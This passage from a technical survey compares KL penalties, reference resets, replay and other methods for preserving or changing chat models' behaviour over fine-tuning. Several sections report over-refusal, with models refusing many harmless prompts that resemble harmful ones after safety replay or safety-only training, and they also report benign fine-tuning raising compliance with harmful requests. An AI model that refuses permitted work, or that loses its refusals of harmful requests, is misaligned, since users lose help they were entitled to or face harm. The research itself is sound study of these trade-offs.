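The first two terms are a weighted average of the current and old weights, so averaging after every step would be the same as using the L2 penalty with a slightly different learning rate. Occasional averaging is a rougher version that saves memory, because the old weights don't have to be loaded at every step. In a small test on handwritten digits, it worked better than the penalty.

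So averaging also holds a model close to a fixed reference, in weights instead of outputs, and it shrinks wanted changes along with unwanted ones. If the model's logits change in proportion to its weights, an equal mix of the old and new models matches the first stage of Anchored Learning with averaged logits. In that stage, the voice-cloning model refused only 24% of requests, although its fine-tuned copy refused 99%. For the mix to refuse 90%, the lab would have to train the new model until it fulfilled only about one request in 80,000.

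## Whether the harm comes from a fixed reference or from too strong a penalty

Resetting the reference and lowering the penalty coefficient β both let a model move further from where it began. If they have the same effect, the harm that critics attribute to the fixed reference comes from too strong a penalty, and a developer could fix it by lowering β alone.

At the optimum they do amount to the same thing, provided that the reward stays the same. Rewards add up when each stretch of training uses the result of the last as its reference, so after k stretches,

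π_k ∝ π₀ · exp( k · r / β ) = π₀ · exp( r / (β/k) )

This is the optimum of a single run against π₀ at strength β/k, as *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) states in a theorem. In the voice-cloning example, training against a fixed reference with Δ/β = 5 raised refusals from 0.1% to 13%. A second stretch against a refreshed reference would raise them to 96%, and so would a single run with β halved.

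With enough resets, β/k approaches zero. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) likewise treats the choice of reference as a way to control how closely the model stays to its starting point. Training maximizes reward minus the penalty if the initial model remains the reference, and reward alone if the reference is updated every iteration.

### What a reset can still change

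Resetting the reference and lowering β can give the same optimum but still differ in practice. If the reward changes between rounds, resetting preserves what the model learned from earlier rewards, which no choice of β can do with a fixed reference. Resets also make it easier to decide when to stop, because one run passes through the equivalents of β, β/2 and β/3, and the developer can end it when old abilities begin to decline. With a fixed reference, each penalty strength needs its own run.

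Some methods, such as the one in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, train on replies drawn from the reference, so refreshing the reference changes the replies they train on. With eight replies per prompt, the original model produces at least one refusal on fewer than 1% of voice-cloning prompts, compared with about 67% for a refreshed reference that refuses in 13% of replies. Refreshing the reference doesn't increase the number of refusals sampled in this way for ordinary on-policy training, which already samples from the model being trained.

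The path training takes to the optimum may matter more. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study what they call coverage, the average number of samples a model needs to produce one of the best replies. They prove that policy-gradient training can make the best reply exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, even when the starting model gave that reply at least one time in six. Training then stalls for an exponentially long time.

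A small example shows how this can start. Suppose the best reply has a reward of 1 and a probability of 17%, a good reply has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 60%, and the remaining 23% is spread thinly over many replies with zero reward. The average reward is 0.71. A policy-gradient step changes each reply's logit in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This product is 0.049 for the best reply and 0.114 for the good one, so the good reply's logit rises more and the best reply's probability falls at first.

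A penalty toward a fixed reference doesn't prevent this in Huang and colleagues' construction. The penalty's weight, β, has to be very small for the model to get close to the highest possible reward, and a penalty that weak has little effect until the best reply's probability is almost zero. If the developer resets the reference periodically, the penalty can stay strong throughout, because the small changes it allows between resets add up. In a simulation that reset the reference every 100 steps, training converged faster and coverage kept improving.

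So the fixed reference does harm here by forcing the penalty to be too weak. The proof uses a constructed case with one prompt and a separate parameter for each reply. It shows that the collapse can happen, but not how often it happens in language models, where Huang and colleagues expect it to persist.

Ackermann and colleagues, who also derive the equivalence with β/k, come closest to a direct test in language models. When they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, runs that reset the reference scored about the same on the reward model as runs with a weaker fixed penalty, but did significantly better on the true reward. They argue that resets, like their own method, steer training away from sharp peaks in the reward. This explanation is less certain than the result, because their theory assumes continuous actions and a language model's tokens are discrete. Still, resetting the reference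 seems to have a benefit that weakening the penalty does not, at least when the reward is a learned estimate. The comparison does not cover forgetting.

### Sweeps of the penalty strength

OpenAI's 2022 results with InstructGPT are evidence that the wrong penalty strength is not the whole problem. If it were, some value of the KL coefficient β would let a model learn the new target and keep its old abilities. But a much larger β did not repair the model's losses on older language tasks, and mixing pretraining data into the round did better. Resetting the reference would have helped little, because at the optimum a reset only weakens the penalty. A likelier cause, proposed by Luo and colleagues, is that the penalty covers only the new round's prompts.

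Lin and colleagues found something similar in the PPO runs where weight averaging beat a KL penalty. They tried penalty strengths (β) of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and stronger penalties reduced forgetting only partly.

Their sweep stops at 0.05 because training failed below that. Between 0.05 and 0.3, a weaker penalty led to a higher final reward, as the theory predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its highest achievable reward, a pattern they saw across more than 20 runs. It would suddenly refuse to answer, or break off in the middle of a sentence.

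Lin and colleagues couldn't reach the theoretical optimum for β = 0.025 by setting β to 0.025. A run at β = 0.05 with one reset has the same optimum, but it might have stayed stable because it keeps a stronger penalty throughout.

The penalty may not have been the only problem, either. Collapses came with a sharp rise in the error of the critic, a second network that PPO uses to predict rewards. Lin and colleagues went back three iterations, restarted the critic and let it warm up before training the model again. Training still collapsed after another 10 to 20 iterations, but by then the reward was much higher. A developer who had also reset the reference at that point might have credited the new reference for the improvement.

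*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports experiments in which Qwen2.5-7B and a chat-trained Llama 3.1 8B learned mathematics from checkable rewards at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With the two versions of the penalty that trained stably, raising β lowered scores on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not in the training data. The weakest penalty was therefore best for both. Better mathematical reasoning probably helps with college science, though, so those scores are weak evidence of how well a penalty protects unrelated abilities. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, Riemer and colleagues found a useful middle value.

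### When the program computes a different penalty

The same β can mean different things in different training programs, because they estimate KL divergence from samples in different ways. With u = π_ref/π for each sampled token, as before, three formulas are common:

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ · (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

Under the usual conditions, the k1 and k3 estimators both average to the true KL divergence. But training follows the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. Whether it does depends largely on where the program applies the estimator.

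A program can apply the KL penalty through the reward or through the loss. In the first method, it subtracts β times the KL estimate from each reply's reward and treats the result as a constant when differentiating. Replies that have become much more likely than they were under the reference then get a lower reward, and the policy gradient makes them rarer. In the second method, the program adds β times the estimate to the loss and differentiates the estimate's formula. This leaves out part of the true gradient, because changing the model also changes which replies it samples.

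The true gradient of reverse KL is

E[ log( π / π_ref ) · ∇ log π ]

Putting k1 in the reward gives exactly this. Putting k1 in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, since the reference drops out on differentiation, and so it adds noise without holding the model anywhere. GRPO puts k3 in the loss, which replaces log(π/π_ref) with 1 − π_ref/π. The two are nearly equal while the models agree, and then they part:

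| Token's probability compared with the reference | Correct coefficient | Coefficient with k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times higher | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| Twice as high | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| The same | 0 | 0 |
| Half as high | −0.69 | −1 |
| 1,000 times lower | −6.9 | −999 |

A positive coefficient lowers the probability and a negative one raises it. With k3 in the loss, the coefficient never exceeds 1, however rare the behaviour was in the reference. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that this version in effect minimises forward KL at each token. For the voice-cloning lab at β = 0.2, the earlier calculation gave about 80% refusals under a forward penalty and 13% under a reverse penalty. A fixed reference could therefore restrict a lab that used GRPO much less than the standard formula predicts.

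The bottom row is the dangerous case, because a token that has become very rare gets a huge push when the model samples it. That push was the suggested reason why β = 0.0001 could matter in NVIDIA's long runs. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that ProRL put k2 in the loss. For a token 10,000 times rarer than under the reference, k2 gives a coefficient of about −9, which is almost zero once multiplied by 0.0001. If they are right, this strengthens the case that the recovery after each reset came from clearing the optimiser, which the NVIDIA group did at the same time, rather than from the reference.

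In the on-policy experiments of *A Comedy of Estimators*, k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable for Qwen at high β and for Llama at every β except 0.1. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and the former, which gives the correct gradient, did better. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on the science questions for Qwen, and 15.9% and 3.7% for Llama.

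Liu and colleagues compared k2 in the loss with k3 in the loss. They prove that k2 there has the correct gradient, if one treats a whole reply as a single choice. They trained Qwen2.5-Math with GRPO at a high β of 0.5 and averaged its scores on mathematics and on general reasoning:

| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion weights | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 |
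| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 |

As predicted, using k1 in the loss gave results close to those with no penalty. With the other two, the model lost about half of its gain in mathematics and most of its gain in general reasoning. Here the model trained with the correct gradient scored slightly lower, apparently because that gradient held it closer to the reference.

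The two studies therefore disagree about whether correcting the gradient improves scores. Penalty strength alone doesn't explain the disagreement, since *A Comedy of Estimators* reports similar results at β = 0.3 and 1. The starting models and training algorithms also differed. Both studies used a fixed reference in every penalised run. Changing only the penalty's formula or its position made a stable run collapse, so some of the harm attributed to a fixed reference may come from how the penalty is implemented.

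A fixed reference also helped in one set of runs. Training was unstable without a penalty when it used replies from copies of the model up to ten updates old, a common way to save time. Either of the two stable versions of the penalty steadied training at β = 0.005.

### A network that has become harder to train

A third possibility, unrelated to the penalty, is that earlier rounds may have left the network less able to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues brought this problem, called loss of plasticity, to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. They and others showed that image models trained on a sequence of datasets gradually become worse at learning each new one. Researchers have linked the decline to units that rarely activate, weights that grow very large, and loss surfaces so sharply curved that ordinary steps overshoot.

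Something similar can happen in a small language model. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, pretrained a GPT model with 0.1 billion weights on Wikipedia articles, then trained it on a mixture of those articles and other web pages. The longer the first phase had continued past its best checkpoint, the worse the model did in the second. Their remedy acts on the weights between the two phases. It replaces each weight matrix W with the closest matrix whose columns are at right angles and have length one:

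W̃ = W · (Wᵀ W)^(−1/2)

With this change, even the model with the longest first phase learned well. Starting again from random weights did worse than doing nothing, because it threw away useful knowledge. None of this involved a reference model, so a network can be hard to retrain even without one. But the model was tiny by current standards, and it had overfitted a small collection of text, which developers of large chat models would try to avoid.

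*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that pretraining affects how well larger models learn later. The researchers pretrained Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models with up to 4 billion weights, changing only the weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks. Weight decay is usually set to 0.1, but the pretraining values that led to the best results on reasoning tasks were 1.0 for short runs (20 tokens per weight) and 0.3 for long ones (140 tokens per weight).

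In the long pretraining run, the OLMo model finished with a loss of 2.609 at a weight decay of 0.1, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. A developer choosing by pretraining loss would pick the model trained at 0.1, but the other two did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The models that learned most from fine-tuning were sometimes less stable, losing more of what they knew before it.

Weight decay was the only thing that differed, so it caused the difference in later learning, though it is less clear how. Models with higher weight decay overfit less and had internal states that were easier to sort into categories, but Han, Bordt and colleagues describe these links as correlations. Their experiments show that two models given the same training, with no reference in the loss, can learn different amounts. They start from raw pretrained models and cover only one round of fine-tuning,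 so they don't show that a chat model learns less easily after several rounds.

One remedy for loss of plasticity also uses a fixed reference. Regenerative regularisation, which Saurabh Kumar, Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy proposed in 2023, pulls the weights towards the values they had before any training. The penalty is otherwise the same as the L2 pull towards a starting model, but it is meant to preserve the ability to learn.

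A reference can therefore stay fixed permanently and still help plasticity, which counts against the idea that fixing the reference causes the harm. Fixed references differ in their effect because random initial weights encode no learned behaviour, whereas a trained chat model's weights encode everything it has learned and perhaps damage from earlier rounds. The pull towards the reference can also be too weak to preserve plasticity or so strong that it slows learning. In the *FIRE* experiments on images, pulling the weights towards their initial values (L2init) led to slower convergence than adjusting them once between datasets.

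Pulling a language model all the way back to random weights would erase what it has learned, so a lab couldn't apply this remedy unchanged to its chat model.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The experiment needs a chat model that has been through several rounds of fine-tuning and has a habit, such as flattery, that it already breaks in about one reply in ten. If it broke the habit less often, every run might fail because too few of the sampled replies would be free of it. All runs would use the k1 estimate of KL divergence in the reward, so that β is comparable across them.

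One group of runs would keep the reference fixed and use penalty weights of β, β/2, β/4 and β/8. Another would keep the weight at β and divide training into one, two, four or eight stretches, resetting the reference between them. All runs would be the same length and clear the optimiser state on the same schedule. The researchers would compare learning and retention at equal KL divergence from the original model, because runs with the same β can move different distances from it.

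To test the network itself, researchers could also train the current chat model without a penalty, then repeat that run with a copy made by distilling the model into the original pretrained weights. The copy would give nearly the same replies as the current model but would not have been through all the rounds of fine-tuning.

| Comparison | If the penalty is too strong | If the reference being fixed does the harm | If the network is hard to train |
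|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker fixed penalty against resets | Both work equally well | Resets work better | Both learn poorly |
| No penalty | Learns well | Learns well | Learns poorly |
| Fresher copy, no penalty | No better than the old network | No better than the old network | Learns better than the old network |

More than one explanation could be true at once, and the answer may depend on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues' result suggests that resets would have an advantage with a learned reward model. A reward that a program can check has fewer errors for training to exploit, so that advantage could shrink or disappear.

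## What each method does to safety behaviour

Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes a chat model more willing to fulfil harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured this in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat-trained models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Most runs used LoRA and only 1,600 examples. Training on general instructions and answers raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests the most. Alpaca, a popular dataset of this kind, raised it by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs on the seven main models. Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) went from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% after training on one of three instruction datasets. Maths problems and medical exam questions usually changed the rate by a few points, although maths raised it by 23 to 35 points in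 one model.

To test whether these models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each starting model's internal states, froze it, and applied it to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the classifier separated the two kinds as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, where the model computes the first token of its reply, the internal states for harmful requests had moved closer to those for harmless ones, and they had moved furthest in the models that complied most. The classifier shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Still, the result resembles the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues described, and it may explain why a few hundred examples can be enough to protect refusals.

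### Two ways to use the same 500 examples

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned the chat versions of Mistral (7 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on three harmless tasks in turn: completing Python code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They used 5,000 examples per task and tried all six task orders. Without protection, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

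Every task order ended above the starting rate, but the final rates varied widely. When Llama learned the science questions first, its rate rose to only 10.4% after that task. The two orders that ended with the science questions had an average final rate of 47.7%. A developer who tested each task separately on a fresh copy of the model would miss much of this damage.

As protection, they mixed a buffer of 500 safety examples into every round, the set of 350 refusals and 150 helpful answers mentioned earlier. These examples could enter the loss in two ways:

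L = L_task + b · L_replies + a · L_logits

L_replies is the ordinary SFT loss on the written replies in the buffer. L_logits is the average squared difference between the current model's logits and the starting model's logits on those same replies. With a = 1 and b = 0, this is dark experience replay, which Pietro Buzzega and colleagues proposed in 2020. Their version records the logits when each example enters the buffer, so the targets can come from different stages of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recorded all the logits before the first round, which made the chat-trained starting model a fixed reference for the whole sequence.

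The next table averages results over the three orders in which every method was run. HC is the harmful-compliance rate, and the other columns are over-refusal rates on two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Method | Mistral HC | Mistral OR-Bench | Llama HC | Llama OR-Bench | Llama XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chat model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
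| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Matching logits | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Replaying replies | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

Matching logits prevented the rise in harmful compliance on both models and left them close to where they began. But both models had faults to begin with. Mistral initially fulfilled more than half of the harmful requests, and after three protected rounds it still fulfilled 46.7% of them. Llama initially refused 72.4% of the harmless lookalikes in OR-Bench. Unprotected training happened to cut this to 11.1%, while matching the old logits left it at 74.9%.

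The starting model has a matching loss of zero however it behaves, so the matching term never pushes training to correct its faults. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's buffer contained only harmful prompts that the starting model already refused and harmless ones that it already answered. The reference was therefore right on every prompt in the buffer, but Mistral's faults on other prompts remained. An unfiltered buffer might have made the result worse, since the matching term would also have kept the probability of refusal low on harmful prompts where Mistral used to comply.

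Replaying the replies works differently because they came from a public dataset, WildJailbreak, rather than from the model. Even where Mistral already refused, its wording differed from the dataset's, so the loss stayed above zero and training kept making refusals more likely. This pressure to refuse probably spread to prompts outside the buffer, including harmless ones. Mistral's harmful compliance fell to 1.0%, but its over-refusal rate on OR-Bench rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Llama's over-refusal rate had little room to rise on OR-Bench, but it rose fivefold on XSTest.

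The written-reply and logit-matching terms interfere with each other. Adding the written replies to unprotected training cut Mistral's harmful compliance by 68.6 points, but adding them to logit matching cut it by only 39.6. For Llama, the combination looks better than replaying replies alone, with nearly the same harmful compliance and less over-refusal. For Mistral, it improves one of these rates by 6 points and worsens the other by 6, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse.

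Including more harmless examples also helps reduce over-refusal. On Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried the combined method in two orders with a buffer split evenly between harmful and harmless prompts. Over-refusal on OR-Bench fell by 11 to 15 points, but harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6 points. None of these differences were visible in the scores on the three tasks. Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, so a developer who checked only task scores would have judged the four models equally good.

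They also tracked the direction in each model's internal states that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, which other researchers have linked to refusal. Keeping this direction close to the starting model's did not predict safety. On a scale where 1 means an identical direction, Mistral scored 0.98 after matching logits, 0.72 after replaying replies and 0.74 with no protection. The direction had turned about equally far in the last two models, but the model trained with replayed replies fulfilled 1% of harmful requests and the unprotected model fulfilled 70%.

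#### How far the result reaches

The contrast between the two terms appeared again with other random seeds and in a single task order with Gemma 2 (9 billion weights). But the models are all small, and the sequences have only three tasks. The buffer always held 500 examples from one dataset. Each term had a weight of either 0 or 1, and a smaller weight on the written replies might have kept most of the safety with less over-refusal. The table therefore compares particular settings, not the best each method can do. Automated judges scored every reply, and the harmful prompts were plain requests that made no attempt to get round the model's refusals.

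The filter also makes the experiment less informative for the voice-cloning lab, because the buffer contained none of the prompts that the starting model got wrong, which are the ones the lab needs. The lab could train on written replies for the two kinds of request it wants to change and match the old logits on everything else, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test this split.

SafeLoRA protects a model's weights instead of its outputs. It uses the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its raw pretrained version to identify safe directions, then projects some of the fine-tuning updates onto them. With one setting used for both models, Llama's harmful compliance fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but its over-refusal on OR-Bench rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Mistral did not improve at that setting. The strictest setting, tested in only one training order, lowered Mistral's harmful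 compliance from 77.5% to 50.4%, about its starting rate.

### Where over-refusal comes from

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-weight model on adversarial safety examples alone raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks from 20–22% to 74–84%. A control run raised the rate by only 8 to 10 points, so the safety data caused most of the increase. The same safety-only training brought a 3-billion-weight model's rate to 90–94%. As intended, it also cut the larger model's compliance with disguised harmful requests from 11.5% to about 3% or less.

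*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) proposes that models refuse harmless prompts because they learn to associate refusal with features of harmful training prompts that harmless prompts often share. For example, "How do I kill a frozen process?" shares the verb "kill" with harmful questions. Mixing in ordinary instructions doesn't break the association, because few of them contain the trigger. In one reinforcement learning run with Alpaca as the harmless data, refusals of harmless test prompts rose from 10% to 67%. A set of 248 harmless examples written around the triggers gave a much better balance between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones than about 22,000 examples from Alpaca.

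Matched examples do not fully prevent over-refusal. The harmless prompts in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's buffer already resembled harmful ones, yet Mistral still refused most of OR-Bench. However, the buffer had more than twice as many refusals as helpful answers, and balancing the two helped.

### Treating safety as the first task in a sequence

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared a wider range of methods over a single later round of fine-tuning. They gave the pretrained Llama 2 (7 billion weights) one round of safety training on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned the resulting model on school maths, film reviews or Python code. Each cell below gives the harmful-compliance rate, followed by the score on the new task.

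| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| MagMax (merging weights) | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
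| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |

Dark experience replay left Mistral fulfilling 46.7% of harmful requests in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's study, but gave rates below 1% in Alssum and colleagues' study. The most likely reason is that the reference models differed. Alssum and colleagues recorded the logits of a model that had just learned to refuse, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recorded those of a chat model that complied with about half of harmful requests.

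The 66% after ordinary training on maths is surprising because Cao and colleagues found that the same maths dataset usually did little harm. They fine-tuned finished chat models, which the publishers had already trained much more thoroughly than one round of 10,000 examples would. They also used far less maths, training on 1,600 examples once each rather than 5,000 examples three times each. Either difference could explain the gap.

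EWC failed in two ways. After fine-tuning on maths, the model had learned the task but fulfilled 44.8% of harmful requests. After code, it was much safer but scored only 8.5 on the task, against 20.7 for ordinary SFT. If the penalty had the same strength in both runs, it was too weak for maths and too strong for code. Importance scores for single weights may also be a poor measure of what keeps a model refusing harmful requests.

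A-GEM gave up the least on the new tasks among the methods that kept harmful compliance below 2% throughout. It has no reference model at all. At each step it computes the gradient g on the new data and the gradient g_safe on stored safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

g ← g − ( g · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖² ) · g_safe

Otherwise it leaves the update unchanged. To a first approximation, a step can then reduce the loss on the safety examples but not increase it. So unlike logit matching, this constraint doesn't hold a model to its old faults. But it doesn't stop a model from refusing more, and Alssum and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal for it.

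The comparison reports over-refusal for only a few methods, in separate runs where a tenth of the new data was deliberately harmful. Dark experience replay refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, Learning without Forgetting between 1.4% and 3.0%, and ordinary SFT about 1%. There is no figure for the starting model, so dark experience replay may have raised the rate or only preserved it. Its buffer paired harmful prompts with refusals and had no similar but harmless prompts to balance them. Learning without Forgetting uses no stored safety examples, which probably helped keep its rate lower.

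### A penalty that barely helped, and a filter that did

Learning without Forgetting compares the old and new models only on the new task's data, yet it cut harmful compliance after fine-tuning on maths from 66.0% to 2.7%. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that a KL penalty on the new task's data did far worse. The paper fine-tuned three chat models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The figures are harmful-compliance rates averaged over the four stages.

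| Method | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Qwen 3 (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data, no protection | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty towards the chat model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| A random fifth of the data | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| A selected fifth of the data | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The KL penalty had almost no effect on safety, but it also had little effect on learning. On all three models, average task scores with the penalty were within two points of those from unprotected training. The penalty may have been too weak, and Bach and colleagues report only one setting. The version of Learning without Forgetting that Alssum and colleagues used is also a stricter kind of constraint. It matches all of the model's last internal state, whereas a KL penalty puts little weight on tokens that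 both models give a low probability, such as those that begin a refusal when the prompt is an ordinary maths question.

The last row is Bach and colleagues' own method, which needs neither a reference nor safety data. For each training example they compute the size of its gradient,

G = ‖ ∇ L(example) ‖

which measures how hard that example pushes on the weights. From every batch they first discard examples with unusually high or low loss, and then keep the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. Training on the examples with the largest gradients moved models away from their chat-trained versions and towards the raw pretrained ones. Limiting the size of each update, a standard precaution, hardly helped, which suggests that the trouble lies in particular examples more than in large steps.

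Training on a random fifth of the data also reduced harmful compliance on every model, so some of the benefit comes from using less data. Selection reduced it further. Compared with using all the data, selection didn't lower average task scores on the two Qwen models and barely lowered them on Llama. Its advantage also depends on the order of tasks. When the medical questions came before the maths, Llama's harmful compliance rate was 1.0% with selection and only 7.8% with a random fifth. Computing the gradients made training about 50% slower, roughly the same slowdown as with the KL penalty.

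The filter removes the examples with the largest gradients. In the instruction dataset, these had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group, and many were classification questions with one-word answers. A chat model tends to write at length, so these short answers differ at nearly every token from what the model would have written, although nothing about the examples is unsafe.

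That makes the filter a poor tool for a lab that wants to change its model. An example that refuses a voice-cloning request would have a large gradient because the old model almost never refuses one, so the filter would tend to discard it. It would also tend to discard plain replies meant to replace flattering ones. A method with no reference in its loss can therefore block the same updates as a fixed reference. The filter may also preserve over-refusal. Bach and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, though they put the general instructions first in the sequence partly to reduce it.

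### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

If on-policy training causes less forgetting, it should also do less damage to refusals. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that it does. Models trained by reinforcement learning on maths or code stayed as safe as before or became safer when tested on five sets of harmful prompts.

They also derive a condition for this from the optimum of the penalised objective. Suppose that the model can take several routes through a reply, and that route i succeeds with probability g and is safe with probability s. Training multiplies the probability of each route by w = exp(g/β) and rescales. The share of safe replies therefore changes by

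Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where both terms are averages under the reference. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays exactly where it was, however small β is. This is plausible for arithmetic, where a wrong answer is no more dangerous than a right one. It is less plausible when the reward is a rating of helpfulness, because a full answer to a harmful request can look very helpful.

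For cases where the two are related, Cho and colleagues prove that the share of safe replies changes by at most √χ², where χ² is another measure of the distance between the trained model and the reference. This bound is often too loose to use. For example, if the reference gets a prompt right half the time and the trained model always gets it right, then χ² = 1/0.5 − 1 = 1, so the bound allows the share of safe replies to change by up to 100 percentage points.

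A bigger problem is that the proof treats each prompt separately. A round of maths training contains no requests for help with a burglary, so it changes the model's replies to them only because the network uses the same weights for every prompt. The proof leaves this out. In the experiments, training method was not the only difference between the models. Cho and colleagues trained three models themselves on GSM8K, which did little harm in most of Cao and colleagues' supervised runs, whereas the supervised models were two published reasoning models with different training data. None of the five test sets measures over-refusal.

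### Safety training that anticipates later rounds

All of these methods need the cooperation of whoever does the later fine-tuning, and a lab that publishes its weights can't count on that. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) introduces fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), which instead changes the safety round so that its results survive ordinary fine-tuning afterwards.

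A usual safety round maximises the average reward of the model π. FRPO maximises the lowest average reward that any later model Q could have while staying near π:

min over Q of E_Q[ r ], subject to KL( Q ‖ π ) ≤ ρ

Here r scores the safety and helpfulness of a reply, and ρ is the distance that later training is expected to cover. The worst model within this distance has a familiar form:

Q(y) ∝ π(y) · exp( −r(y)/λ )

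This is the reward-tilted reference with its sign reversed. It makes bad replies more likely instead of good ones, and λ, which depends on ρ, plays the part of β. Putting Q back into the problem and adding the usual penalty gives the quantity that FRPO maximises:

−λ · log E_π[ exp( −r/λ ) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

As λ grows, the first term approaches the average reward. When λ is small, the worst replies dominate it. For example, a model that earns 1 on nine replies in ten and 0 on the rest has a higher first term than a model that always earns 0.8 when λ is large, but a lower one when λ is small.

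| Model | Average reward | First term at λ = 2 | First term at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 90% of replies, 0 in 10% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45 |

The second model scores higher under the ordinary training objective, but 10% of its replies are failures, and later training can amplify them. A change with a KL divergence of about 2 would be enough to raise that share to 94%. The first model has no failures to amplify, so it scores higher under FRPO at λ = 0.2.

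Sabbaghi and colleagues trained chat versions of Mistral and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 billion weights, for safety on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either GRPO or FRPO. They tuned β so that both methods ended at a similar distance from the reference. They then fine-tuned the models in the ordinary way on Alpaca or maths problems. Afterwards, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. Weaker learning did not explain the difference, since Mistral's maths score after fine-tuning was 56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO. Across 48 other combinations of dataset, learning rate and adapter size, the FRPO version of Mistral also kept more of its safety reward.

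The idea also applies beyond safety. Another experiment taught mathematics in the first round and coding in the second. After GRPO, accuracy on a maths test fell from 73.0% to 42.3% in the coding round, whereas with FRPO at λ = 2 it fell from 73.0% to 64.5%. The coding scores were almost the same. At other values of λ, maths accuracy varied irregularly between 44.5% and 63.1%, so part of the advantage at λ = 2 may be luck.

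The protection is limited by the prompts and samples used in training. The distance ρ is an average over the safety round's prompts, so the objective does not cover kinds of request missing from those prompts. Training also estimates the worst case from eight sampled replies per prompt, so a failure that happens once in a thousand replies will seldom appear. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that replay still helped. When they mixed newly generated replies to 5% of the safety prompts into the maths round, the FRPO model kept more of its safety reward than a GRPO model given the same treatment.

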